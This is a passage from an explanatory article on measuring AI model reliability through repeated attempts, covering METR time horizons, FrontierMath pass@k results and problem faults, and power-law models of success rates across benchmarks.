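High success rates are also hard to measure. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of lengths. This agrees with the rule of three from the first section, by which 300 tasks without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1 per cent. If errors made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model would have a 99 per cent horizon of zero.

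Even with enough tasks, a 99 per cent average could mean that the model fails each task one time in a hundred, or that it always fails the same one task in every hundred. A second attempt helps only in the first case.

The 50 per cent horizon is also very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which differ widely in difficulty even when they take humans the same time. More runs on the same tasks would not remove that uncertainty.

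Kwa recommended a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian fitted one. They let difficulty rise with task length at a rate that varies along the scale, using the same shape for all 26 models. On tasks left out of the fit, their estimates did better than a logistic baseline on all 12 of their accuracy measures.

The new curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. A small gain in ability there raises the success rate on all of them at once and lengthens the horizon quickly. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A few models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era, account for much of the improvement in accuracy. For the strongest models, the new curve and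 METR's are almost the same.

### Horizons of up to 27 hours

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks whose answers can be checked. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, whereas the 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019.

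If the slope of 1.8 for individual tasks still holds, a task that a model solves one time in twenty today would be solved about two thirds of the time after two doublings of the time horizon, or a little over seven months. This projection is rough because the slope comes from one model's results on tasks of about two hours.

The update also covers work that a program cannot mark, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two examples. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. An evaluator must choose what counts as a success before defining a single-attempt success rate for such work, and two judges may choose differently.

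METR's results page includes models released up to the spring of 2026, but it gives the split into thirds only for GPT-5. Anyone can calculate the same split for models up to Claude Mythos Preview from METR's public repository (METR, 2026), which lists the outcome of each run behind the time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian's figure of 83 per cent comes from these data, but it pools all 26 models and tasks of every length, so it does not show whether newer models are more consistent than GPT-5 at their own horizons.

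## FrontierMath: 32 runs of one model, and what later models solved

METR's split of GPT-5's results is based on about six runs per task. In October 2025 Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own mathematics test, 32 times. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports the results and estimates what share of the problems the models of the time could solve with unlimited retries. Stronger models have since attempted the same problems, many of which Epoch AI has found to be faulty.

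Mathematicians wrote the several hundred problems in FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. The main set, Tiers 1 to 3, ranges from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4 is a smaller set of research-level problems. Epoch AI publishes a few examples and keeps the rest private. Burnham's figures are for the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

### Why guessing is negligible

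A model can run Python code while working on a problem, and it answers by submitting a Python function that returns one value. Most answers are large integers or complicated exact expressions. For example, the answer to one public problem, as first worded, was 281,718,171,540, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

Guessing matters more when a model has many attempts. On a multiple-choice question with ten options, a model guessing at random would be right at least once in 32 attempts 97 per cent of the time. Even with a 1 per cent chance of guessing correctly on each attempt, it would get at least one right answer on 28 per cent of the problems it could not otherwise solve. A twelve-digit number is far harder to guess, so Burnham could treat one success in 32 runs as a sign that GPT-5 could find the answer.

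A correct answer does not show that the model could prove it. The mathematician Jay Pantone wrote two Tier 4 problems that models later solved. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Pantone judged the solutions valid but noted that both used numerical shortcuts the problems were not meant to allow.

### What each doubling of the runs added

Burnham meant to run GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, but a bug in the evaluation software selected medium. In single runs under Epoch AI's usual limit on the amount of text, the high setting scored 27 per cent and the medium one 25, so the bug probably made little difference. The 32 runs had ten times that limit.

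The table compares GPT-5 with two hypothetical models that have the same single-run score, one for each pure pattern. The last column shows OpenAI's 16 runs of its ChatGPT Agent system, which can also search the web.

| Runs (k) | Problems GPT-5 solved at least once | GPT-5's pass@k | Pure per-item pattern | Pure per-attempt pattern | ChatGPT Agent's pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | 29% | 29% | 27% |
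| 2 | 101 | 35% | 29% | 50% | 34% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 29% | 75% | 40% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 29% | 94% | 45% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 29% | 99.6% | 49% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 29% | over 99.9% | not run |

The second run added 16 solved problems out of 290, a gain of about 0.055, which equals the within-item variance. The total variance at a score of 29.3 per cent is 0.293 × 0.707, or 0.207, so the intraclass correlation is 1 − 0.055 ÷ 0.207, or about 0.73. This is close to the median of 0.744 on the LeetCode problems and within the range of 0.66 to 0.76 for GPT-5 on METR's two-hour tasks. If GPT-5 has solved a FrontierMath problem once, it has an 81 per cent chance of solving it again. If the problems have equal slopes, its score would at first rise with ability only about a quarter as fast as that of a model with a 29 per cent chance on every problem.

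For ChatGPT Agent the same calculation gives an intraclass correlation of about two thirds.

GPT-5's pass@1 and pass@2 are consistent with a wide range of results for 32 runs. A model with those two figures could have solved as few as 36 per cent of the problems, if it had an 81 per cent chance on each of those and no chance on the others. It could have solved as many as 94 per cent, if it always solved 23 per cent and had an 8 per cent chance on each of the rest. GPT-5 solved 46 per cent, near the bottom of this range, so it must have had little or no chance on most of the problems it usually failed.

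The gains from later runs show roughly how many problems GPT-5 solves at each success rate. Going from 16 runs to 32 added about four problems, mostly ones the model solves between 3 and 6 per cent of the time, because it has usually solved easier problems within 16 runs and usually fails harder ones in all 32. Going from four runs to eight added about nine, mostly with success rates between 11 and 22 per cent. So there were fewer problems at lower success rates, except for the large group at or near zero.

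Burnham was checking whether FrontierMath followed a pattern seen on some other tests, in which every doubling of the runs adds the same number of problems. If that continued, pass@k would eventually reach 100 per cent. Instead, GPT-5's gains shrank from 5.4 percentage points at the first doubling to 1.5 at the fifth, falling by about one point each time. On that trend, 64 runs would add half a point and further runs would add nothing, and Burnham put the limit at below 50 per cent. If each gain were instead about 73 per cent of the one before, the average ratio so far, the remaining gains would total about four points, for a limit near 50 per cent. Burnham also noted that a very slow rise without any limit would fit the data.

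### Another 1,000 attempts at ten problems

A model might still solve many problems if it had hundreds of attempts at each. To check, Burnham randomly picked ten of the 125 problems that no model had solved in any run, and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. It solved none of them.

GPT-5 had now failed each of the ten problems 132 times in a row, but its success rate on any one of them could still be as high as 2.2 per cent. Together, the 1,000 new attempts rule out an average success rate above about 0.3 per cent. They also support the assumption about guessing, because if GPT-5 had a 1 per cent chance of guessing each answer, it would fail 1,000 times in a row in only about one in 23,000 such tests.

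Ten problems are a small sample, though. If 30 of the 125 had been solvable within 100 attempts, a random draw of ten would have missed all 30 about 6 per cent of the time. Burnham concluded only that there was no "gold mine" of problems that more runs would solve.

The check would also miss problems with many steps. In Burnham's example, a problem has ten steps and GPT-5 gets each one right half the time, so it solves the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. It would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and it would have an 88 per cent chance of failing all of 132 attempts. Burnham would still count this problem as within GPT-5's reach.

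### The estimate of 70 per cent

Burnham then pooled all 127 runs that Epoch AI had collected on these problems: the 32 by GPT-5, the 16 by ChatGPT Agent and 79 by other models or under other conditions. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems at least once, or 57 per cent. No single run solved more than 29 per cent.

Different models mostly solved the same problems. Burnham sorted the runs into six groups, with all the GPT-5 runs in one and all the ChatGPT Agent runs in another. Of the 165 problems, 140 were solved by at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group had solved, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14. Burnham attributes this to ChatGPT Agent being the only system with web search, since some of the problems require adapting obscure published results.

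The limit of 70 per cent comes from adding expected future gains to the 57 per cent. Unlimited runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would add about seven points, six of them from ChatGPT Agent. The other models had too few repeated runs to extrapolate, so Burnham gave them another six points, the same as ChatGPT Agent. Adding these gains together counts any problem they share more than once, so the estimate is too high if anything.

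The extrapolation for ChatGPT Agent may instead be too low. Successive doublings of the number of runs added 6.9, 5.9, 4.8 and 4.0 points. Burnham continued the series by subtracting one point each time, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0. But each gain was also about 83 per cent of the one before. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, they would add nearly 20 more points and bring ChatGPT Agent alone close to 68 per cent, though it would need around 500 runs to pass 60. Sixteen runs are too few to tell which pattern the gains follow.

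Some of the other 30 per cent would be faulty problems. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7 per cent of problems had errors. Burnham allowed for 10 per cent, leaving about 20 per cent of FrontierMath that was sound but out of reach.

### Old and new problems on Tier 4

When Burnham wrote, Epoch AI was projecting that a model would score 70 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3 in the first half of 2026. Burnham proposed checking, once that happened, how much of the gain came from problems that some model had already solved at least once. If all of it did, models would only have become more reliable, but if much of it came from problems no model had solved, that would be a real advance in capability.

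In October 2025, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that models had solved nine of its 48 private problems at least once. GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses more computing per answer, solved six problems in each of two runs. Four were the same in both runs, so it solved eight different problems in all. That implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.6, but the figure is rough, because there were few problems and one run used the ChatGPT website while the other used Epoch AI's software.

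By January 2026, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI then ran GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 11 of those 13 (85 per cent) and four of the other 35 (11 per cent), for a total of 15 out of 48 (31 per cent). Past success by other models therefore strongly predicted which problems the new one would solve, as expected if models share a scale of difficulty.

The previous best score was 19 per cent, or nine problems, all necessarily among the 13. GPT-5.2 Pro solved six more problems in total, two more of those 13 and four new ones. By Burnham's test, most of the gain was an advance in capability, though older models may have missed some of the four new problems only by chance.

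OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, but the results show no sign that this gave its models an advantage on those problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of those 28 and ten of the 20 that Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI.

One author of a problem that remained unsolved suspected that models got it wrong because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. Retrying would help little if models made the same mistake each time.

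GPT-5.4 Pro set the next record, and most of its gain was on problems that other models had already solved. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that it scored 50 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38 per cent, or 18 problems, on Tier 4. Earlier models had solved 18 Tier 4 problems between them, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 17 of those. It solved only one of the other 30, apparently because it found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

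Epoch AI also ran the ordinary GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4, at its extra-high reasoning setting. Its pass@10 was 38 per cent, so ten runs of the ordinary model together solved about as many problems as one run of the Pro version. One of the ten runs solved another problem that no model had solved, which brought the pooled total to 20 of 48.

### Faults in 42 per cent of the problems

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), it fixed 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five more from Tiers 1 to 3 and seven from Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent Burnham had allowed for.

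A model can be marked wrong for a correct answer because of a mistake in the problem or in the grading software. Several models had answered 281,718,171,540 to the public problem mentioned above. That was correct for the problem as written, but a mistake in the wording had made it a different problem from the one its author intended. In January, Epoch AI had found that its grading software was rejecting correct answers to a Tier 4 problem from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

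Many of the 125 problems that no model had solved by October 2025 were probably faulty. Epoch AI corrected or dropped 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. A model was unlikely to match the stored answer to a seriously faulty problem, because it would have had to reach the same wrong number, so the faults were probably concentrated among the unsolved problems. Burnham drew the ten problems for the extra runs from that group. Even if faults were no more common there than elsewhere, about four of the ten would have been faulty, and no number of attempts would have shown whether GPT-5 could solve those.

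Faulty problems also make the per-item pattern look stronger than it is. In the extreme case, where GPT-5 never received credit on a faulty problem, it solved 51 per cent of the roughly 166 sound ones on a single run and 81 per cent in 32 runs, and the intraclass correlation falls from 0.73 to about 0.61. Some faults were surely minor enough for a model to get credit anyway, so the true correlation probably lies between those two values.

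Scores from before and after the correction are not comparable. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35 per cent on the old Tier 4, or 17 problems out of 48, and 72.5 per cent on the new one. GPT-5.5 may have failed all seven of the dropped problems and all 12 of the faulty ones that Epoch AI later fixed. If it then solved those 12, its score would become 29 out of 41, or 71 per cent. The correction can therefore explain nearly the whole rise, but only if GPT-5.5 solved almost all the repaired problems. Rankings changed less than scores, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, describes them as broadly similar before and after.

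The faults may also explain why the pooled total on the old Tier 4 had almost stopped growing. It was 17 after GPT-5.2 Pro and 20 after GPT-5.4, and as many as 19 of the 28 problems still unsolved then were faulty.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87 per cent on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3 in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. That is well above Burnham's limit, and it came within the period that Epoch AI had projected for 70 per cent. Fable 5 solved about 248 of the 285 private problems, at least 83 more than the 165 that the models of October 2025 had solved between them. But Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected up to 123 problems, more than enough to account for the difference, so the score does not show that Fable 5 solved problems the earlier models could not.

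Tier 4 provides better evidence, because Epoch AI corrected fewer of its problems. Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 private problems there (88 per cent). Models had already solved at most nine of those 36 by October 2025, and Epoch AI later repaired at most 14, two in January and 12 in June. So at least 13 of the 36 were sound all along, and no model had solved them by October 2025. Anthropic has no access to the private problems, so it could not have trained Fable 5 on them.

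Burnham's limit of 70 per cent described the models of October 2025 and was not a forecast for later ones. It applied to a version of the test that Epoch AI has since replaced, and it was partly due to the many faulty problems in that version.

Scores on the corrected Tier 4 kept rising after June. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 83.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 97.6 per cent, or 40 of 41 problems, for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI calls the tier saturated. With one problem left unsolved, the tier can no longer show which of two stronger models is better.

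### Five solutions to 68 open problems

Epoch AI introduced a much harder test on 1 September 2026. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model must write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, so it cannot succeed by guessing. Each attempt has a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

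GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, a score of 3 per cent, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying agent software. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Solved in | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 |
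| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 |

Treating all the attempts alike gives an intraclass correlation of about two thirds, similar to the other cases. But every solution to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and every solution to the other three cost more. With the test's $300 budget, Astra would probably solve the same two problems nearly every time and almost never solve the others. Its score of 3 per cent is therefore close to the pattern of a few items solved reliably, and part of what looks like luck in the table comes from differences in budget.

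Astra made 172 attempts at the other problems and solved none, which puts its average success rate on them below about 2 per cent. Problems like these can still be nearly within the next model's reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that the unreleased OpenAI model behind the 722 papers of October 2026 solved many of the 68 at once. Astra had solved only five, so the OpenAI model had probably solved some that Astra had failed every time, about a month after Epoch AI published Astra's results.

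## Repeated sampling and the long tail of hard problems

GPT-5's gains from retries on FrontierMath had nearly stopped after 32 runs, but some much weaker models kept solving new problems after thousands of attempts. The weaker models' results fit a third pattern, in which single-attempt success rates vary by many orders of magnitude from problem to problem. Such a model solves some problems one time in ten, others one time in 1,000 and others perhaps one time in a million.

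*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the puzzle that failures fall exponentially with repeated attempts on any one item, but fell much more slowly, as a power law, across a whole test. If each attempt at an item has a probability p of success, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. When p is 5 per cent, that chance is 0.6 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.0035 per cent after 200. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.2, for example, it takes 32 times as many attempts to halve the share of items still unsolved, and another 32 times as many to halve it again.

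### 10,000 attempts at each problem

The mathematics results behind the puzzle come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024). The title alludes to the theorem that a monkey typing at random forever will eventually type any given text. The researchers drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from open models that were small even then. One test used 128 randomly chosen problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and models that included the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

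The Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27 per cent of the problems per attempt and 57 per cent at least once in 10,000 attempts. These results fit neither reliable success on a few problems nor an equal chance of success on every problem. A score of 0.27 per cent amounts to about a third of one problem per pass through the set, so a model that solved only a few problems reliably could not have reached 57 per cent. A model with a 0.27 per cent chance on every problem would have solved about 93 per cent of them after 1,000 attempts and nearly all after 10,000.

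Llama 3 8B, a stronger model from Meta, solved 82.9 per cent of the problems within 100 attempts and 98.4 per cent within 10,000. But when the researchers chose one final answer without the answer key, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, no method improved accuracy by more than about one percentage point from 100 to 10,000 attempts.

Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted most of the curves, though not Llama 3 8B's curve on a test of formal proofs. In the form that Schaeffer and colleagues use, it is

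−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants for each model and test. When a model has solved nearly all the items, −log(pass@k) is almost the same as the share still unsolved, so b sets how fast that share shrinks.

A success on MATH required only the right final answer, so some successes may have been guesses. To check for this, Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama 3 8B's successful solutions to GSM8K problems and judged more than 90 per cent sound, even on problems the model rarely solved. But they checked only Llama's solutions to school-level problems, and a much weaker Pythia model may have guessed more often. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of guessing a three-digit answer is almost certain to succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts, so part of Pythia's tail could reflect how easy the answers are to guess.

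### How exponentials add up to a power law

Schaeffer and colleagues first checked the exponential rule on Brown's data. For each of the 128 problems, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as it should if the attempts are independent and p stays fixed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) supports the assumption that p stays fixed. In five sessions with the same model at the same temperature, each problem's success rate varied hardly more than chance would predict.

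The power law must therefore come from how p varies between problems. If f(p) is the density of problems at each success rate, then

pass@k = 1 − ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of problems unsolved after k attempts. After 1,000 attempts, a problem with a p of 1 per cent has a 0.004 per cent chance of still being unsolved, while one with a p of 0.01 per cent has a 90 per cent chance. The unsolved problems are thus mostly those with p below about 1/k, and each further attempt lowers that threshold slightly. How fast pass@k rises depends on how many problems lie just below the threshold.

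Suppose that the density near zero has the form

f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1),

where C and b are positive constants. For large k, only small values of p matter, and there (1 − p)^k is almost equal to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp then takes k out of the integral:

share unsolved ≈ C × k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b).

The remaining integral equals the gamma function Γ(b), which depends only on b. Each problem's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with repeated attempts, but the problems still unsolved are increasingly those with very low p. The sum over problems therefore follows a power law whose exponent is the b in the density.

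Conversely, if −log(pass@k) follows a power law with exponent b for large k, then the density of p must behave like p^(b−1) near zero, provided that it is smooth there and no group of problems has p exactly zero. When b is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Not every distribution of success rates gives a power law. If every problem has the same p, as with model B, the average failure rate falls exponentially too. The same happens if p varies but never drops below some minimum, because few problems remain unsolved once k is well above 1 divided by that minimum. If the density of p is proportional to 1/p above the minimum, equal numbers of problems have p between 1 and 2 per cent, between 2 and 4 per cent, and so on. Each doubling of k then adds about the same number of solved problems until k nears 1 divided by the minimum.

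For the Pythia models on MATH, the fitted exponent rose with model size, from 0.194 for the smallest to 0.370 for the largest. According to the fits, the smallest model solves 0.03 per cent of the problems with one attempt each and 26 per cent with 10,000 attempts each. The largest solves 1.6 per cent with one attempt and 87 per cent with 10,000. Halving −log(pass@k) takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest.

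The theorem describes the unsolved share when k is large enough for a model to have solved nearly everything, and most of these models were far from that point. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the unsolved share could be the sum of two power laws, a large one that falls quickly and a small one that falls slowly. A fit to the first few hundred attempts would then find the exponent of the first, although the second determines the unsolved share at much larger k. The Pythia data show that success rates varied very widely, but they are weaker evidence for the exact shape of the tail.

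Schaeffer and colleagues guess that tails of this shape occur because benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to write about a curve that follows a neat law. If the second guess is right, power laws are less common than the published cases suggest.

### A long tail with a 5 per cent score

The long-tailed pattern can produce the same benchmark score as the other two. Suppose that the success rates of a model E follow a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). With α = 0.2 and β = 3.8, the average is 0.2 ÷ 4, or 5 per cent. The share of items that E has not solved after k attempts is

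(3.8/4) × (4.8/5) × (5.8/6) × … × ((k + 2.8)/(k + 3)),

and for large k this falls as k^(−0.2), so α is the exponent of the power law.

E solves 16 per cent of the items more than one time in ten, and those items account for three quarters of its score. Its success rate is between 1 and 10 per cent on another 29 per cent of the items, between 0.1 and 1 per cent on 20 per cent, and below 0.1 per cent on the remaining 35 per cent.

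| | Model A: 5% of items always solved | Model B: every item at 5% | Model E: long tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on one attempt | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Pass@2 | 5% | 9.75% | 8.8% |
| Pass@20 | 5% | 64% | 32% |
| Pass@100 | 5% | 99% | 49% |
| Pass@1,000 | 5% | over 99.9% | 68% |
| Pass@10,000 | 5% | over 99.9% | 80% |
| Intraclass correlation | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

After two runs of the test, E would look much like B. E's intraclass correlation is only 0.2, because that measure depends on the averages of p and p², and an item with a p of 0.1 per cent adds almost nothing to either. The difference becomes clear at 20 attempts and large at 100, when B has solved practically every item and E about half.

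The three models also differ in how many attempts each new success takes. Suppose an evaluator tries each unsolved item once per round. In the first round, all three models need 20 attempts per solved item. B still needs 20 in every later round, and A never solves another item. E needs 25 in the second round, 30 in the third and 120 in the 21st, because the remaining items are increasingly the hard ones.

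Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) proved in *More Bang for the Buck* that working in rounds is the best way to use a fixed number of independent attempts when nobody knows in advance which items are hard. Retrying one item until it is solved before moving on eventually gets stuck if the exponent is below 1, because the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen item is then infinite. On a set of reported bugs in real software, the researchers' method solved as many problems as retrying one item at a time, with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

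### What a better model would gain

For rarely solved items, a gain in ability has much the same effect as more attempts. If all items have a slope of 1, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on each by 2.72. For an item with a small p, this is nearly the same as making 2.72 times as many attempts. For items with a higher p, the extra attempts help more than the gain in ability. Three more units of ability multiply the odds by about 20, so the current model's pass@20 is approximately an upper limit on the single-attempt score of a successor three units stronger. Model B's pass@20 is 64 per cent, and such a successor would score 51 per cent. For model E, the figures are 32 and 27 per cent.

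A gain of one unit would raise E's score from 5 to 10 per cent, and a gain of two would raise it to 18 per cent. The same gains would raise B's score to 12.5 and 28 per cent. More than two thirds of E's initial rate of improvement comes from the 16 per cent of items that it already solves more than one time in ten. Items with lower success rates then contribute most of the improvement, and between the third and the sixth unit the score rises by nine or ten points per unit. E passes 50 per cent after a little over five units, and B after three. After ten units E is at about 80 per cent and gains only about four points per unit, while B would be above 99.9 per cent.

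Under the third pattern, a forecaster would expect the score to rise fairly steadily over several generations of models, and then the remaining, very hard items to take a long time to solve. This differs from the sudden jump that B can produce and the standstill that A can produce.

Brown and colleagues found some evidence that better models resemble older ones given more attempts. When they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k, the curves for models of the same family on the same test had similar shapes but were shifted horizontally. For example, switching to a larger model in the family might have the same effect at every k as multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed number.

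The Pythia exponents complicate this. A pure horizontal shift would change a and leave b the same, but b nearly doubled from the smallest model to the largest. Larger models may have gained most on the hardest problems, which would make the tail thinner and the final stage of progress faster than in the example of E. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies a simplified linear model in which the gain from repeated attempts also depends on training, although its repeated draws are noisy versions of the right answer, not a model's answers. Alternatively, the formula may be only approximate, so that fits to different stretches of the same curve give different exponents.

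*DecompRL* (2026) converts the power law into a distribution of difficulty. If the fitted formula holds at every k, then −log p follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its long tail on the side of the hard items. When p is small and the slope is 1, −log p is about the gap between an item's difficulty and the model's ability. The distribution's scale is 1/b, which is about 5 units for the smallest Pythia model and 2.7 for the largest.

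The Gumbel distribution arises when one takes the largest of many random quantities. *DecompRL* suggests that it may appear here because a problem can be difficult in several separate ways, with the worst of them setting its overall difficulty. If so, training that removes the worst obstacle helps only until the next-worst one limits the model.

### Estimating the tail from fewer attempts

Measuring a tail directly takes many samples. Brown's data on MATH required 1.28 million answers for each model. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer samples, which estimates the distribution of p and calculates the curve from it.

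An evaluator first runs the model n times on each item and counts the successes. The evaluator then chooses a family of distributions for the items' success rates, such as the Beta with an added parameter for the highest success rate. Schaeffer and colleagues needed that parameter because the highest success rate for most of the Pythia models was well below 100 per cent, often 1 or 10 per cent. Next, the evaluator sorts the items into bins by observed success rate. The lowest bin runs from 0 to 1/n and holds every item that the model never solved. Finally, the evaluator chooses the parameters that make the observed bin counts most probable and calculates pass@k from the fitted distribution.

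On the full Pythia data, this method gave exponents close to those from fitting a line to the pass@k curve. On simulated data with a known exponent, its relative error was about ten times smaller than the line fit's, or equivalently, it needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts for the same accuracy.

The method uses the number of items in the lowest bin but has no information about where in the bin they lie. It assumes that the shape of the distribution among the solved items continues smoothly down to zero. If some items are impossible, the forecast for large k will be too high, and data from fewer attempts will not reveal the error. Model E has a p below one in 10,000 on about 22 per cent of its items. If p were zero on all of those, pass@100 would fall by 0.04 percentage points and pass@1,000 by less than half a point, but with unlimited attempts the model would solve about 78 per cent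 of the items instead of all of them.

For a model that samples its text, p is never exactly zero, but it can be zero for practical purposes, sometimes because the item is faulty. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama 3 70B solved every GSM8K problem in Brown's sample except one, and the answer key for that one was wrong. None of the Pythia models solved any of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests with the same number of attempts, so there is no distribution of nonzero success rates to extrapolate into the lowest bin.

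Kazdan and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the first method, later found that its bins distort the fitted distribution and give too much weight to the hardest items, so the method consistently underestimates pass@k for large k. They replaced the bins with the exact probability of each item's count of successes. For an item that failed all n attempts, this probability is the average of (1 − p)^n over the fitted Beta distribution, so repeated failures count as evidence that p is low without implying that it is zero.

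They also changed how they assigned attempts, giving each new one to the item with the fewest successes so far and breaking ties in favour of the item with the fewest attempts. On the MATH and CodeContests data, their forecasts were closer to the measured results than those of either older method. Fitting a line to the curve was the least accurate method, and sometimes gave predictions that a model would solve more than 100 per cent of the problems.

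Meir and colleagues estimate the exponent from how quickly the number of attempts per newly solved item rises. If p follows a Beta distribution, this number rises by 1/α each round, which is 5 for model E. For Llama 3.1 8B on the coding test HumanEval, 15 rounds gave an exponent of 0.34, the same value the researchers got from the pass@k curve over 100 attempts. Two larger models solved nearly all the problems within a few rounds, leaving too few unsolved for an estimate.

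All these forecasts are hardest to check at very large numbers of attempts, where they matter most. Kazdan and colleagues compared theirs with 10,000 real attempts per problem, too few to measure success rates below about one in 10,000. They note that AI companies may need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts.

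## Terminal tasks and reinforcement learning: turning occasional successes into reliable ones

Retries also help small models on long jobs, where an attempt can take dozens of steps. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, ran three models up to 32 times on each of 189 terminal tasks. In a terminal task, an agent types commands into a computer to do a job such as configuring a server, repairing a program or processing data. Every attempt started on a fresh copy of the machine and succeeded if it passed the task's own tests.

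The 100 easier tasks came from OpenThoughts-TBLite and the 89 harder ones from Terminal-Bench 2.1. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B is a small model with nine billion parameters. Tmax-9B is the same model after further training by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has 744 billion parameters.

| Model and tasks | Score on one attempt | Pass@32 | Average success rate on tasks solved at least once |
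|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, easier | 42.0% | 85.0% | 49% |
| Tmax-9B, easier | 55.1% | 84.0% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2, easier | 72.8% | 92.0% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harder | 21.6% | 56.2% | 38% |
| Tmax-9B, harder | 31.5% | 61.8% | 51% |

Qwen solved 50 of the 89 harder tasks within 32 attempts, a result between the two pure patterns. With a 21.6 per cent chance on every task, it would almost certainly have solved all 89. If it had always solved the same tasks, it would have solved only about 19.

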